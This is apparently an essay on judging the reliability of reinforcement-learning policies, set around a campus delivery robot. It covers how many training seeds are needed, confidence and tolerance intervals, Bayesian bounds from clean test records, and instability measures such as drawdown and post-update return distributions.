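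The choice of test situations also adds error. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares networks with and without memory on tasks in small grid worlds. The differences in final success between seeds were real, so training more seeds would reduce the uncertainty in the average, while repeating the evaluations would not help much. But with only 64 test maps, no number of seeds could determine the success rate of the network without memory on new maps to within 5 percentage points, because the choice of maps alone caused a larger error. A vendor who trains 50 robots and tests them all at one crossing has the same problem.

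It therefore helps to check whether an error bar covers variation across episodes or across seeds. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) trains agents with eight seeds and states that its intervals are over episodes, not seeds. With enough episodes, such intervals can become very narrow without indicating how an agent trained with a ninth seed would perform.

### What a clean set of runs can rule out

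For a hazard, the important question is often how likely a run is to produce an unacceptable policy. Let p be that probability. If runs are independent, the chance that n of them all succeed is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If one training run in ten fails, three runs will all succeed 73% of the time (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the vendor needs 29 runs, because 0.9ⁿ first falls below 0.05 at n = 29 (ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 ≈ 28.4).

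A buyer usually has the opposite problem. The vendor reports ten runs without a failure, and the buyer wants to know how high the failure rate could still be. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which ten clean runs would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

If more than 26% of training runs fail, ten runs in a row without a failure would happen less than one time in twenty. The probability that the true failure rate is below 26% also depends on what the buyer believed before seeing the runs, so it is not necessarily 95%. For a larger number of runs, n, all without a failure, the 26% bound becomes roughly 3/n.

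| Runs, all successful | Chance of this if one run in ten fails | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 63% |
| 5 | 59% | 45% |
| 10 | 35% | 26% |
| 20 | 12% | 14% |
| 29 | 5% | 10% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 6% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 3% |

Bringing the bound below 5% takes 59 clean runs, and bringing it below 1% takes 299. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) includes a similar calculation. If all 50 of its seeds reach the later phase of a task, the 95% interval for the chance that a new seed will do so is 92.9% to 100%. That allows a failure rate of up to 7.1%, slightly more than the 6% in the table, because the interval is two-sided and allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side.

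A small number of training runs can miss rare failures. When Patterson and colleagues trained deep Q-learning agents on a task called PuddleWorld, about 5% of runs ended with very low performance. A set of ten runs would include none of these failures about 60% of the time, making the training recipe look better and more consistent than it is. In their experiments, they needed about 20 runs to reflect the variation properly and 30 to estimate average performance accurately.

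A small sample can also make a program look less reliable than it is. In *RLDISCOVER*, an early set of three MountainCar runs included two failures and averaged −178.6. Over ten runs, the same program succeeded eight times and averaged −144.9. If one run in five fails, three runs will include at least two failures about 10% of the time.

The bound also assumes that the vendor reports every run. If a recipe fails 30% of the time and the vendor trains 20 robots, there is a 98% chance that at least ten succeed. The vendor can then report only ten successes and no failures, and the buyer will calculate a bound of 26%, below the true rate. The two papers in Henderson and colleagues' list that averaged only their best runs had a similar problem.

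Evaluators also have to define failure before looking at the results, and test each policy enough times to detect it. As with Policy B, 100 trips are far too few to detect a crash that happens once in 10,000.

### Confidence intervals and tolerance intervals

Most reinforcement learning papers that report an interval use a *confidence interval* for the mean. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) gives the usual approximation:

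95% confidence interval ≈ μ ± 1.96 σ/√n

Here μ is the average over n runs and σ is their standard deviation. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the recipe's true average. With few runs, the multiplier 1.96 is too small because σ is itself uncertain. Patterson and colleagues give the correct values as 2.262 for ten runs and 4.303 for three, provided the scores roughly follow a bell curve.

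The *bootstrap* does not assume a shape for the distribution of scores. The computer draws n scores at random from the n observed ones, putting each back after drawing it, so some scores can appear more than once and others not at all. It records the average of this sample and repeats the process perhaps 10,000 times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of these averages.

For Recipe A, the bootstrap interval is about 89.4 to 90.5. For Recipe B, it is 74 to 98, because the failed run appears more often in some artificial samples than in others, and each appearance lowers the average by 8 points. Nine of B's ten runs scored 98, and the other scored 18. The interval describes B's average reasonably well, but a buyer who read it as a forecast for the next robot would expect a score of at least 74 and would have a one-in-ten chance of getting 18.

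More runs narrow the interval for the mean, because its width is proportional to 1/√n, but B still fails just as often. After 1,000 runs the vendor might know B's average is 90 to within two points, but the next run would still score either 98 or 18.

The bootstrap also can't account for outcomes missing from the sample. If a recipe like B fails one time in ten, there is a 35% chance that ten runs include no failure. Every score is then 98 and the interval has no width. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, reports that on two of its tasks the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to agree and the next 17 differed from them.

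Agarwal and colleagues reduce the problem by combining tasks. Their *stratified* bootstrap resamples runs separately within each game, then calculates a summary over all the games. Three runs on each of 26 Atari games, for example, provide 78 scores to draw from (Agarwal and Castro, 2021, *RLiable*). The resulting interval estimates which overall scores would be likely if the experiment were repeated with different runs. Agarwal and colleagues checked the intervals against 200 runs of one algorithm and found them accurate with as few as ten runs per game, but too narrow with three. The method is useful for comparing algorithms across many games, but less useful for a campus with one road crossing, where the failures that matter happen at the crossing and scores on other tasks cannot substitute for them.

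To estimate the spread of future runs, Patterson and colleagues recommend a *tolerance interval*. The user chooses a share β of future runs to cover and an acceptable error rate α. With β = 0.9 and α = 0.05, the procedure should, 95% of the time, produce an interval that contains at least 90% of future runs. It starts with the 5th and 95th percentiles of the observed scores, then widens the interval to allow for the small sample, by an amount calculated from the binomial distribution. It doesn't assume that the scores follow a distribution of any particular shape. As the number of runs grows, the interval approaches the recipe's true spread instead of shrinking to zero width.

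Estimating the range in which most future runs will score takes more runs than most experiments have. If we assume nothing about the shape of the score distribution, the widest interval the data can support is from the lowest observed score to the highest. We need at least 46 runs to be 95% confident that this interval covers 90% of future runs. With ten runs, we can be 95% confident only that it covers about 61%.

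Somebody who cares only about bad results can use a one-sided version, which needs fewer runs. With 95% confidence, at least 90% of future runs will do at least as well as the worst of 29 runs. The failure calculation gives the same number by the same reasoning. If more than a tenth of runs scored below some level, 29 runs would very probably include one of them.

### Comparing two recipes

To compare the averages of two recipes, researchers also need enough runs to detect a difference that really exists. The usual target is an 80% chance of detecting it with a 5% false alarm rate. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped and both recipes have the same standard deviation σ between runs, the number of runs per recipe for a true difference Δ is approximately

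n ≈ 16 (σ/Δ)²

Detecting a difference as large as the standard deviation takes about 16 runs of each recipe, and a difference half that size takes about 64. The same formula applies to language models, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) estimates that detecting a gain of 2 percentage points takes about 99 runs.

Yes-or-no outcomes can require even more runs. In *Memory or a Clock?*, detecting a 10-percentage-point gap in the share of seeds that learn the task takes 93 seeds, and detecting a 5-point gap takes 369. A vendor who claims to have reduced the share of failed runs from 10% to 5% therefore needs far more than a handful of runs from before and after the change.

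Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then drew smaller samples from the results to see how much published scores could vary. Estimating the median score across games with adequate precision took closer to 50 to 100 runs than the 20 or 30 conventionally considered enough. Reliably detecting a 25% improvement took 25 runs, and detecting a 10% improvement took 100. The interquartile mean needed considerably fewer runs.

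Agarwal and colleagues also found that some published comparisons depended on how researchers scored a run. The published results for an algorithm called CURL used the highest score reached during training, while other papers used the score at the end. When they scored an older algorithm, DER, the same way as CURL, it did far better than the published figures for CURL. More runs would not have corrected the original comparison, because it scored the two algorithms differently.

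### How many runs researchers make now

In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues found that three to ten runs were typical, mainly because of the computing time required. Five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games took over 1,000 days on a single GPU.

Recent papers vary widely in how many seeds they use. *Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions* (2026) reports results over five seeds, *CRAX* uses ten for its main results, and the automata-learning paper uses 50, but *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* describes small numbers of seeds as common in practice. *SoK* (2026), a review of 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity, found no discussion of multiple runs or variance in 38 of them, a partial treatment in 6 and a proper analysis in 22. It recommends at least five runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims.

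The *CRAX* results help explain why five seeds has remained a popular choice. The average width of the confidence interval across tasks fell from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. The paper concludes that seeds beyond the fifth add little on most tasks, although on the hardest tasks the interval was still about 30% wide with ten. That argument is reasonable for the precision of an average but doesn't extend to rare failures, since there is a 59% chance that five runs would miss a fault that affects one run in ten.

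Patterson and colleagues reject cost as an excuse for weak experiments. They argue that a laboratory that can afford only one rat should do different research. A vendor with an expensive training recipe may not have that choice, but it can at least report how many runs it made, including the bad ones, and claim no more than those runs support. If all five of its runs succeeded, the failure rate could still be as high as 45%.

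## If only one policy is deployed, why should the other runs matter?

Suppose the vendor trained ten robots and sold the campus one. Whether that robot stops at the crossing depends on its weights and on the traffic. It would act the same way if the vendor deleted the other nine policies or discovered that they all crash. If the manager knew how often this policy causes a collision, the other runs could not improve a forecast of its next trip. On this view, it is sensible to spend the whole budget on testing the robot that will be in service.

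All of that is true except the final advice. The manager has to estimate the collision rate from tests, and that estimate is very uncertain when failures are rare.

### What a clean test record leaves open

Suppose some of a recipe's training runs produce defective policies that fail once in 1,000 episodes on average, and the rest produce policies that never fail. A defective policy has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 test episodes without a failure (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37).

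If a recipe goes wrong in 30% of its runs, 300 of every 1,000 policies it produces are defective. About 110 of those pass the test, as do all 700 sound ones, so about 14% of the policies that pass (110 out of 810) are defective. If the recipe goes wrong in only 1% of its runs, about 4 of the 10 defective policies pass along with 990 sound ones, and the share is 0.4%. A policy that passes is therefore more than thirty times as likely to be defective if it comes from the less reliable recipe, even when the test reports are identical.

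This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(defective | n clean tests) = d(1 − f)ⁿ / [d(1 − f)ⁿ + (1 − d)]

Here d is the share of the recipe's runs that are defective, f is how often a defective policy fails, and n is the number of clean test episodes. The *prior* is d, the probability of a defect before any tests, and the result is the *posterior*, the probability after them. When f is one in 1,000, the posterior falls as follows.

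| Clean test episodes | 30% of runs defective | 1% of runs defective |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 0.4% |
| 3,000 | 2% | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | 0.002% | 0.00005% |

The buyer of a policy from the worse recipe needs about 3,750 more clean test episodes to lower the chance of a defect from 14% to 0.4%, the level for the better recipe. If defective policies fail only once in 100,000 episodes, the better recipe's advantage is equivalent to about 375,000 clean episodes. In that case, 1,000 clean tests barely change either buyer's estimate, so the recipe's record matters most for rare failures, which tests are least likely to find.

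Engineers met this problem long before learned agents. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider the view that a safety-critical program should be accepted on test evidence alone, and calculate how far such evidence goes. For someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that a program runs for a further time t, after running for a time t₀ without failure, is

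R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running another 1,000, and a 9% chance of running another 10,000. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. For even odds of running a billion hours without failure, the program would first have to run that long without failing in tests, which would take about 114,000 years. Anyone who needs a program that typically runs for a million hours before failing, but can test it for only 1,000, has to be more or less convinced that it is that reliable before the tests begin.

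Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Cheap computers had by then made very long simulated tests feasible, but this shifted the doubt to whether the test equipment is sound and whether the procedure that labels each result a success or a failure can be trusted. They also complained that people wrongly credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what tests can establish. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence someone can collect. If a robot can run a million episodes overnight in a good simulator, testing will easily reveal a defect that shows up once in 1,000. The argument from other runs applies where each test is expensive or the simulator is in doubt.

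An assessor rarely has a full set of prior beliefs to put into Bayes' rule. *Conservative Bayesian inference* needs only a partial set, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Many full sets of beliefs are consistent with that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic answer. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies this method to self-driving cars.

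This means that 14% is the worst case in the robot example, so assuming that defective policies fail exactly once in 1,000 episodes does not understate the risk. Suppose the manager is 70% sure that the policy never fails, has no opinion about how the other 30% is divided among possible failure rates, and wants to know whether the policy fails once in 1,000 episodes or more often. The most pessimistic assumption puts the entire 30% at exactly once in 1,000, because a policy that failed more often would have been more likely to fail during the tests, and one that failed less often would be acceptable.

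*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), discussing the same method, concludes that high prior confidence in a self-driving car could cut the required test mileage to a feasible amount. More recent work on the method, Salako and Muhammad's *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), derives the worst-case probability that a program will run without failure in future. This is closer to what a buyer wants to know than a bound on the program's failure rate. But a high prior reduces the testing needed only if there are good grounds for it, and Littlewood and Strigini are scathing about software methods whose promoters claimed success on little evidence.

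### Learning the prior from other runs

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, turn a familiar sales pitch into mathematics: trust this product, because we built similar ones the same way and they have never failed. They treat the writing of a program as a random draw from all the programs that a development process could have produced. In their simplest model, a share θ of those programs is perfect, meaning that they never fail, and the rest fail with probability π on each use. The probability that k products each get through n uses without failure is then

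[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − π)ⁿ]ᵏ

With training runs in place of software projects, this is the robot example again, and θ is the share of sound runs. (Zhao and colleagues even call a process "consistent" if the reliability of its products differs little, although their mathematics doesn't require it.)

In the worked example, an assessor starts with a 5% doubt that at least 90% of the products are perfect, and a 10% doubt that at least 99% are. The table shows how much of the 5% doubt remains after various clean records.

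| Failure rate of imperfect products | Products observed | Clean uses of each | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 2.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1,000,000 | 2.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 10,000 | 0.05% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 50 | 10,000 | 4.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 50 | 1,000,000 | 0.3% |

Testing each of the ten products a hundred times longer did not reduce the assessor's doubt, because 10,000 uses already expose practically every fault that appears once in 1,000. Observing fifty products instead of ten cut the doubt by a factor of more than forty. In the fourth row, however, faults are so rare that the tests miss 99% of them, and even fifty products that pass barely reduce the doubt.

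Zhao and colleagues doubt that anybody will have fifty products to observe. No company builds fifty reactor protection systems to find out how good its methods are, and random samples of programs hardly exist outside small experiments. The maker of a learned agent can get such a sample more easily, since each new seed is a random draw from the training recipe and requires only computing time. A vendor whose training takes an afternoon can have fifty runs by next month, but a vendor whose training takes half a year and a data centre is in much the same position as the reactor company.

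Littlewood and Strigini give a rule for somebody who knows nothing else about the process. After n successes in n attempts, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After ten sound runs, the next run has a 1 in 12 chance of producing a defective policy. (This is an average over all the defect rates the recipe could have, while the 26% bound for ten clean runs is the highest rate that is still plausible.) Suppose that next policy then passes all 1,000 of the vendor's tests. Without the ten other runs, the prior probability of a defect is one half and the posterior is 27%. With them, the posterior is about 3%.

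Whether that is a big improvement depends on how reliable the policy must be. Littlewood and Strigini considered combining a good record for the process with a long clean test of the product, and judged that this gives more assurance than either alone, but not dramatically more. They had in mind a requirement of one failure in a billion hours, and ten runs don't help show that a policy meets it. For a campus robot, an eightfold reduction in the chance of buying a defective policy could well decide the purchase.

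### The best of ten runs

The vendor who trained ten robots probably sold the one with the highest score. Suppose all ten are equally good, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, about what you would get from testing a robot with an 80% success rate on 400 trips. The highest of ten such errors is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the winner looks about 3 points better than it is, even if everyone is honest. With 100 training runs, the exaggeration grows to 5 points.

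Usually the policies also differ in quality, so choosing the winner helps somewhat. If true quality also varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner of ten scores about 4.4 points above the average, and half of that lead is luck. The vendor is right to pick the winner but shouldn't advertise its score, which on average overstates the policy's true quality by about 2.2 points.

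The remedy is to test the winner again on new episodes and report only the new result. The errors in the second test have nothing to do with the choice, so they average out to zero. This works only once, because if the retest is disappointing and the vendor retests the runner-up instead, the vendor is again selecting by test result.

So this consideration supports studying other runs less than it first seems to. It is a reason either to ask how many runs there were or to insist on fresh tests, and a manager who has adequate fresh tests no longer needs to know how many runs there were. Rare defects are an exception, because a fresh test of 1,000 episodes is no better than the original test at catching a failure that happens once in 100,000. For those defects, the buyer has to rely on the prior.

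The failed runs establish the prior, so discarding them distorts it. Patterson and colleagues note that animal researchers often leave out rats that perform badly, and can defend this because geneticists have found genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks. They advise caution about dropping outliers in training because nobody has an equivalent explanation for a bad run.

### Retraining draws a new policy

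The case for testing one robot and ignoring the rest also depends on the campus keeping the same weights. Suppose that after 10,000 clean trips the manager justifiably puts the probability of a defect at 0.002%. If the vendor then retrains from scratch for a new camera, the manager can judge the new policy only by the recipe's record. If 30% of runs are defective, the probability of a defect rises to nearly 30%.

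The risk accumulates with each retraining. Suppose the vendor retrains once a year, and every new policy has to pass 1,000 clean test episodes before it goes into service. Over five years, the chance that the campus gets at least one defective policy is about 52% with the worse recipe and about 2% with the better one. A regulator that approves a retraining plan in advance is in effect approving the recipe, because the policies don't exist yet.

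Often the vendor continues training from the old weights, so the new policy is more like patched software than the product of a new training run. Littlewood and Strigini observe that most models of software reliability assume that a fix works, or that occasional bad fixes average out. They consider this assumption unacceptable for safety-critical programs, where one bad fix can do unlimited damage, and see no way to regain full confidence except to run the altered program for a long time without a failure. They also cite evidence from large systems in which, after years of repairs, the next fix was as likely to make the program worse as better.

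Some of the old evidence may still apply. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) deals with a self-driving car whose surroundings change, for instance from autumn and winter to spring and summer. If the assessor has reason to believe the new conditions are no more dangerous than the old, conservative Bayesian inference can combine the earlier record with new evidence and reduce how much new driving is needed. The parallel assumption for retraining is that the new policy is no worse than the old one. A manager can defend this assumption if the vendor's past retrainings all gave similar policies, but not if the results were erratic.

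### Runs that nobody inspected

The Bayesian argument requires the number of defective runs, which can't be determined from similar returns alone. How much evidence ten other runs provide depends on how thoroughly someone examined them.

Suppose a vendor's training recipe produces defective policies in either 30% or 1% of runs, and a manager considers the two equally likely. Ten policies from other runs all pass inspection. If the inspection was certain to find the defect, this result has a probability of 2.8% under the worse recipe and 90% under the better one, so the manager should now be 97% confident that the vendor has the better recipe. If the inspection was 100 ordinary episodes per policy, a defective policy usually passes, so the probabilities are 75% and 99%, and the manager's confidence should rise only from 50% to 57%. With 1,000 episodes per policy, it would rise to 88%.

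Zhao and colleagues ran into an extreme form of this. In one version of their model, in which the assessor had stated very few prior beliefs, a clean record from ten products *raised* the doubt about perfection from 5% to 5.7%. A clean record can come from a process that makes perfect products or from one that makes products with faults too rare to have shown up yet. If the stated beliefs allow a process that makes many of these rarely failing products and never an obviously bad one, the most pessimistic reading of the evidence favours that process. Zhao and colleagues fixed the problem by asking the assessor to state slightly more, including an upper limit on the share of products that are imperfect but pass. Still, somebody looking at ten identical high scores should keep in mind that they could come from products with rare faults.

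The kind of failure also matters. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a monitor that watches a self-driving car's plans and decides whether to intervene. In their example, the monitor makes four errors in 50,000 decisions: two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A log that records only the number of errors would look the same if all four had been missed dangers. They find that such coarse logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

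It also takes work to label errors. If the monitor brakes and no accident follows, that doesn't show that braking was necessary, so somebody has to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise. Likewise, if a robot waits at the kerb for ten minutes, its policy may have detected a van or may have learned to avoid shadows, and an inspector has to replay the episode to tell which.

Inspecting ten policies this closely takes money that could go towards testing the one on sale. That testing is the better use of the money for a defect that shows up within a few thousand episodes. For rarer defects, inspecting the other runs is better, provided that the vendor can find such defects without waiting for them to occur, for example by running a targeted search or checking how each policy behaves near the road.

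### Faults that every run shares

Changing the seed doesn't change the reward or the simulator. If the simulator contains no cyclists, none of the ten robots will have learned to handle them, and testing in that simulator won't reveal the problem. The CoinRun agents shared this kind of fault.

In the Bayesian calculation, clean runs can't lower the risk below the probability of a fault that all the runs share. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the simulator omits something that makes every policy dangerous on the real campus. Clean runs in the simulator are equally likely with or without that omission, so the chance is still 5% after ten clean runs or ten thousand. A buyer who had reduced the estimated risk to 0.4% by counting defective runs should raise it to about 5.4%.

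Software engineers once hoped to avoid shared faults by having separate teams write the same program, an approach called *design diversity*. If two versions each fail on 1% of inputs, and fail independently, both fail together on only 0.01%. Experiments found a real gain over a single version, which Littlewood, Popov and Strigini also accept in their review, *Modelling software design diversity*. But Littlewood and Strigini report that the gain was much smaller than independence would imply. Teams made similar mistakes, and even versions that are independent in a strict sense tend to fail together, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose a tenth of the inputs are hard, and each version fails on 10% of those and never on the rest. Each still fails on 1% of inputs overall, but they fail together on 0.1%, ten times the rate you get by multiplying 1% by 1%.

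Ten runs of one training recipe have far more in common than programs written by separate teams, so agreement among the runs is weaker evidence that they are right.

Shared weaknesses do have one use, which is to guide testing. If a robot from another run of the same training recipe misjudges vans in low sun, the deployed robot may well do so too, so testers know to check for it. This use of other runs needs no prior and no theory of recipes, and even someone who cares only about the deployed robot should welcome it.

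### Which runs count as the same recipe?

The calculation treats the share of defective runs as a property of the recipe, so someone has to decide which runs belong to that recipe. The same difficulty arises for *reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that mostly produces true beliefs. Any single belief comes from many processes at once. A person who looks out of the window and recognises a maple has used eyesight, eyesight in daylight, and the habit of identifying trees by their leaves, and these are not equally reliable. The question of which process determines whether the belief is justified is called the *generality problem*, and reliabilists have no agreed answer to it.

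The robot's policy is likewise a product of deep reinforcement learning, of this vendor's software, of that software with particular settings, and of the same software and settings with seed 7. The narrowest description covers only this one policy, since repeating the run with the same seed on the same machine gives the same weights. The broadest includes thousands of agents that have little to do with parcels.

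In 2018 Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied reliabilism to computer simulations too complex for anybody to follow step by step. Under their *computational reliabilism*, a scientist can be justified in believing a simulation's results without seeing inside it, if the simulation is a reliable process. Their grounds for calling it reliable include verification and validation, agreement between different models, the track record of earlier implementations, and expert knowledge. This approach suits learned agents, which are just as opaque, but it leaves open which process has to be reliable. It could be the frozen policy, which produces actions, or the training recipe, which produces policies. Somebody who tests one robot and ignores the rest is judging the policy, which is the right choice for predicting the next action. The recipe's track record can substitute for the policy's own while the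 latter is short.

Zhao and colleagues offer a workable test for which products to count. The new product and the old ones should look like random draws from one population, so that a little more investigation would not reveal a systematic difference between them. They find this assumption most convincing for a product line built by the same team with the same tools and methods, under similar budgets and deadlines, and least convincing for everything built to a given industry standard. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same problem as two sources of error. A small sample may misrepresent its population, and the new product may not belong to that population. Including more kinds of products reduces the first error but increases the second. They add that nobody has a measure of how similar two pieces of software are, such as an automatic landing system and a fly-by-wire system.

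Training recipes are better defined than software projects, since the vendor can list the code, settings, reward and environment and hold them fixed. Tuning complicates this. Suppose the vendor tried 200 combinations of settings, kept the best one and ran it with ten new seeds. If the vendor will keep those settings, the ten runs are the relevant ones. If it will search for new settings each time the robot needs retraining, the search is part of the recipe, and the vendor has done that search only once. Patterson and colleagues call a recipe whose settings are not yet fixed an *unspecified algorithm*.

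Some vagueness about which runs to count is acceptable when buying a robot, though perhaps not in a theory of justification. The manager can calculate the risk from the ten final runs, then from all the vendor's runs in the past year, and see whether the decision changes. If it does, the robot itself needs more testing.

### When direct evidence is enough

A bad recipe can still produce a good policy, and the prior matters less as direct evidence about that policy accumulates. The recipe with 30% defective runs produces a sound policy 70% of the time. If the feared defect shows up about once in 1,000 episodes, a buyer who has seen 10,000 clean episodes can practically ignore which recipe produced the policy. If it shows up once in 100,000, the same 10,000 episodes only lower the risk from 30% to 28%.

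Formal verification can provide direct evidence about a policy without sampling episodes. In *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics*, Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2022) apply it to a policy that steers an underwater vehicle. They take a small region of starting positions, wide enough to allow for sensor error, and calculate an outer boundary around every path the vehicle could follow from there. If the boundary stays clear of the obstacles, every start in the region is safe, including those no tester would have thought to try. They then weight the regions by how often each occurs in use to estimate the probability of a crash from a random start.

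Such a result concerns only the deployed policy and doesn't depend on the other training runs. It does depend on the model used to calculate the paths, and the calculation gets harder with every step because the network acts repeatedly in a partly random world. Dong and colleagues call this problem of scale a major challenge for the field. If a campus's crossing is simple enough to check this way, the campus could reasonably buy from a vendor with a poor training record, but it would have to repeat the check after every retraining.

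## What does instability during training reveal about the final policy?

The campus robot's training run also provides evidence. If the vendor tested checkpoints at regular intervals, the scores form a learning curve, and robots with the same final score can have very different curves. One policy's scores may have risen steadily while another's collapsed halfway through training and then recovered. The manager has to decide whether that collapse is a reason to distrust the second robot, even though it now performs well.

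### Spread, drops and drawdown

Chan and colleagues measure stability within a run in three ways. Suppose a run has five checkpoints with these returns.

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 50 | 80 | 95 | 40 | 92 |
| Change from the previous checkpoint | – | +30 | +15 | −55 | +52 |
| Drawdown | 0 | 0 | 0 | −55 | −3 |

The first measure is the spread after removing the trend, because scores also differ as the policy improves, and improvement shouldn't count as instability. Chan and colleagues subtract the previous score from each score and take the interquartile range of these changes within a sliding window. The interquartile range of all four changes here is 38. If a run climbed evenly from 50 to 92, every change would be 10.5, so the interquartile range of the changes would be 0, while that of the raw scores would be 21.

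The second measure, the worst short-term drop, is the CVaR of the same changes, which here is the average of the worst quarter. There are only four changes, so the worst quarter is a single change, the fall of 55.

The third uses *drawdown*, a term from finance for the fall from the best level so far:

Drawdown at T = R_T − max R_t, over all t up to T

If a policy's return falls by 55 points during training but ends only 3 points below its peak, a buyer who sees just the peak and the final score will miss the fall. Chan and colleagues measure drawdowns, the drops from the highest return so far, and take their CVaR, the average of the worst cases. This also exposes slow declines. If a policy slid from 95 to 40 in five steps of 11, its worst short-term drop would be 11, but its worst drawdown would be 55.

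These numbers depend on how often the vendor tested the agent. If the vendor had tested only the first, third and fifth checkpoints, the scores would have been 50, 95 and 92, and the worst drawdown would have been 3. Chan and colleagues therefore advise comparing drawdowns only between runs tested equally often. Their own curves average recent training episodes, in which the agent was still exploring, so some dips may come from random actions that the finished policy would not take.

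An agent whose training curve is steady can still behave inconsistently after training. For example, SAC beat TD3 on all these measures but still did poorly on variation between rollouts.

### One more update

A learning curve records a single sequence of updates. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) investigated what would have happened if the next update had been different. They took a saved policy, applied one training update and recorded the updated policy's return. They repeated this from the same saved policy with different data. These returns form the *post-update return distribution*.

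The simulated bodies and the policies were deterministic, and every episode in the main experiments started from the same position, so any difference in return came from the update. The study covered 600 policies from three algorithms (TD3, SAC and PPO), with 20 seeds per algorithm and 10 checkpoints per seed. Each policy received 1,000 separate updates, and each updated policy ran for 1,000 time steps.

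To measure how often an update does serious damage, Rahn and colleagues define the *left-tail probability*:

LTP = P[0 ≤ Y < ½ · mode(Y)]

Suppose the delivery robot's return after an update, Y, is most often 14 (the mode), but the return is between 0 and 7 after 60 of 1,000 updates. The left-tail probability is then 6%. The mode is a better reference point than the mean here because these failures lower the mean.

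Policies with similar mean returns differed widely in the spread of their returns and in left-tail probability, the chance of an unusually low return. Some almost never failed after an update, while others lost at least half their usual return after as many as about 10% of updates. For TD3 and SAC, a single update used a minibatch of only 256 records.

The difference also showed in how the policies moved. The researchers compared two SAC policies that controlled a hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and had similar returns. One had a curved gait that was sometimes faster but unstable, and its post-update returns included many failures. The other hopped upright, which could be slower but was very stable.

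To see how the failures happened, Rahn and colleagues selected fragile TD3 policies and paired a successful rollout after one update with a failed rollout after another. In nearly every pair, the two rollouts earned reward at almost the same rate until the robot in the failed one made a sudden misstep. The simulated walker fell over, which ended the episode. HalfCheetah got stuck in a position that earned little reward, though it sometimes recovered. Most of a failed episode could therefore look normal, and a short trial might end before the misstep.

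Chaos is one possible reason that such a small change can matter so much. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, consider systems in which a small difference between two paths grows by a factor of about e^λ at every step, where λ is the *Lyapunov exponent*. Discounting reduces the importance of later rewards by a factor of γ per step. If the difference grows faster than the discount shrinks it, so that λ > −ln γ, a weight change of size δ can alter the return by an amount proportional to δ^p, where

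p = −ln γ / λ

With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.05, p is about 0.2, so making the weight change 1,000 times smaller might make its effect only four times smaller. The theorem concerns episodes of unlimited length. If an episode is finite and the physics is smooth, the return is also a smooth function of the weights, but it can still be very steep.

### From a fragile policy to a safer one

The same run can produce both fragile and robust policies. Rahn and colleagues took pairs of policies with similar returns but different stability and blended their weights:

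θ = αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two sets of weights, and α ranges from 0 to 1. Blending two policies from the same run usually gave a working policy at every value of α, even when more than 100,000 training steps separated them. Blends of policies from different runs often had very low returns. Across 500 pairs of each kind, returns collapsed far less often when both policies came from the same run.

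Rahn and colleagues suggest that each run specialises in one family of behaviours, which would help explain why runs differ. The blending test can't prove this, because two runs could learn the same behaviour and still blend badly. Swapping two hidden units of a network, along with their connections, changes the list of weights without changing the policy.

The paths within runs suggested that a vendor might be able to make a fragile policy safer with a little more training. In the procedure that Rahn and colleagues tested, TD3 proposes an update, and the program estimates the post-update return distributions of the current policy and the proposed one. It keeps the proposed policy only if

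CVaR(proposed) ≥ (1 − δ) · CVaR(current)

where δ is now a small tolerance. Otherwise, it restores the earlier networks and replay buffer and tries again. After 40 updates, this had reduced the left-tail probability more than ordinary TD3 had.

A useless policy can score very well on left-tail probability, because a robot that earns almost no reward has little reward to lose. CVaR was used instead because it favours policies whose worst post-update returns are high, so it accounts for performance as well as stability.

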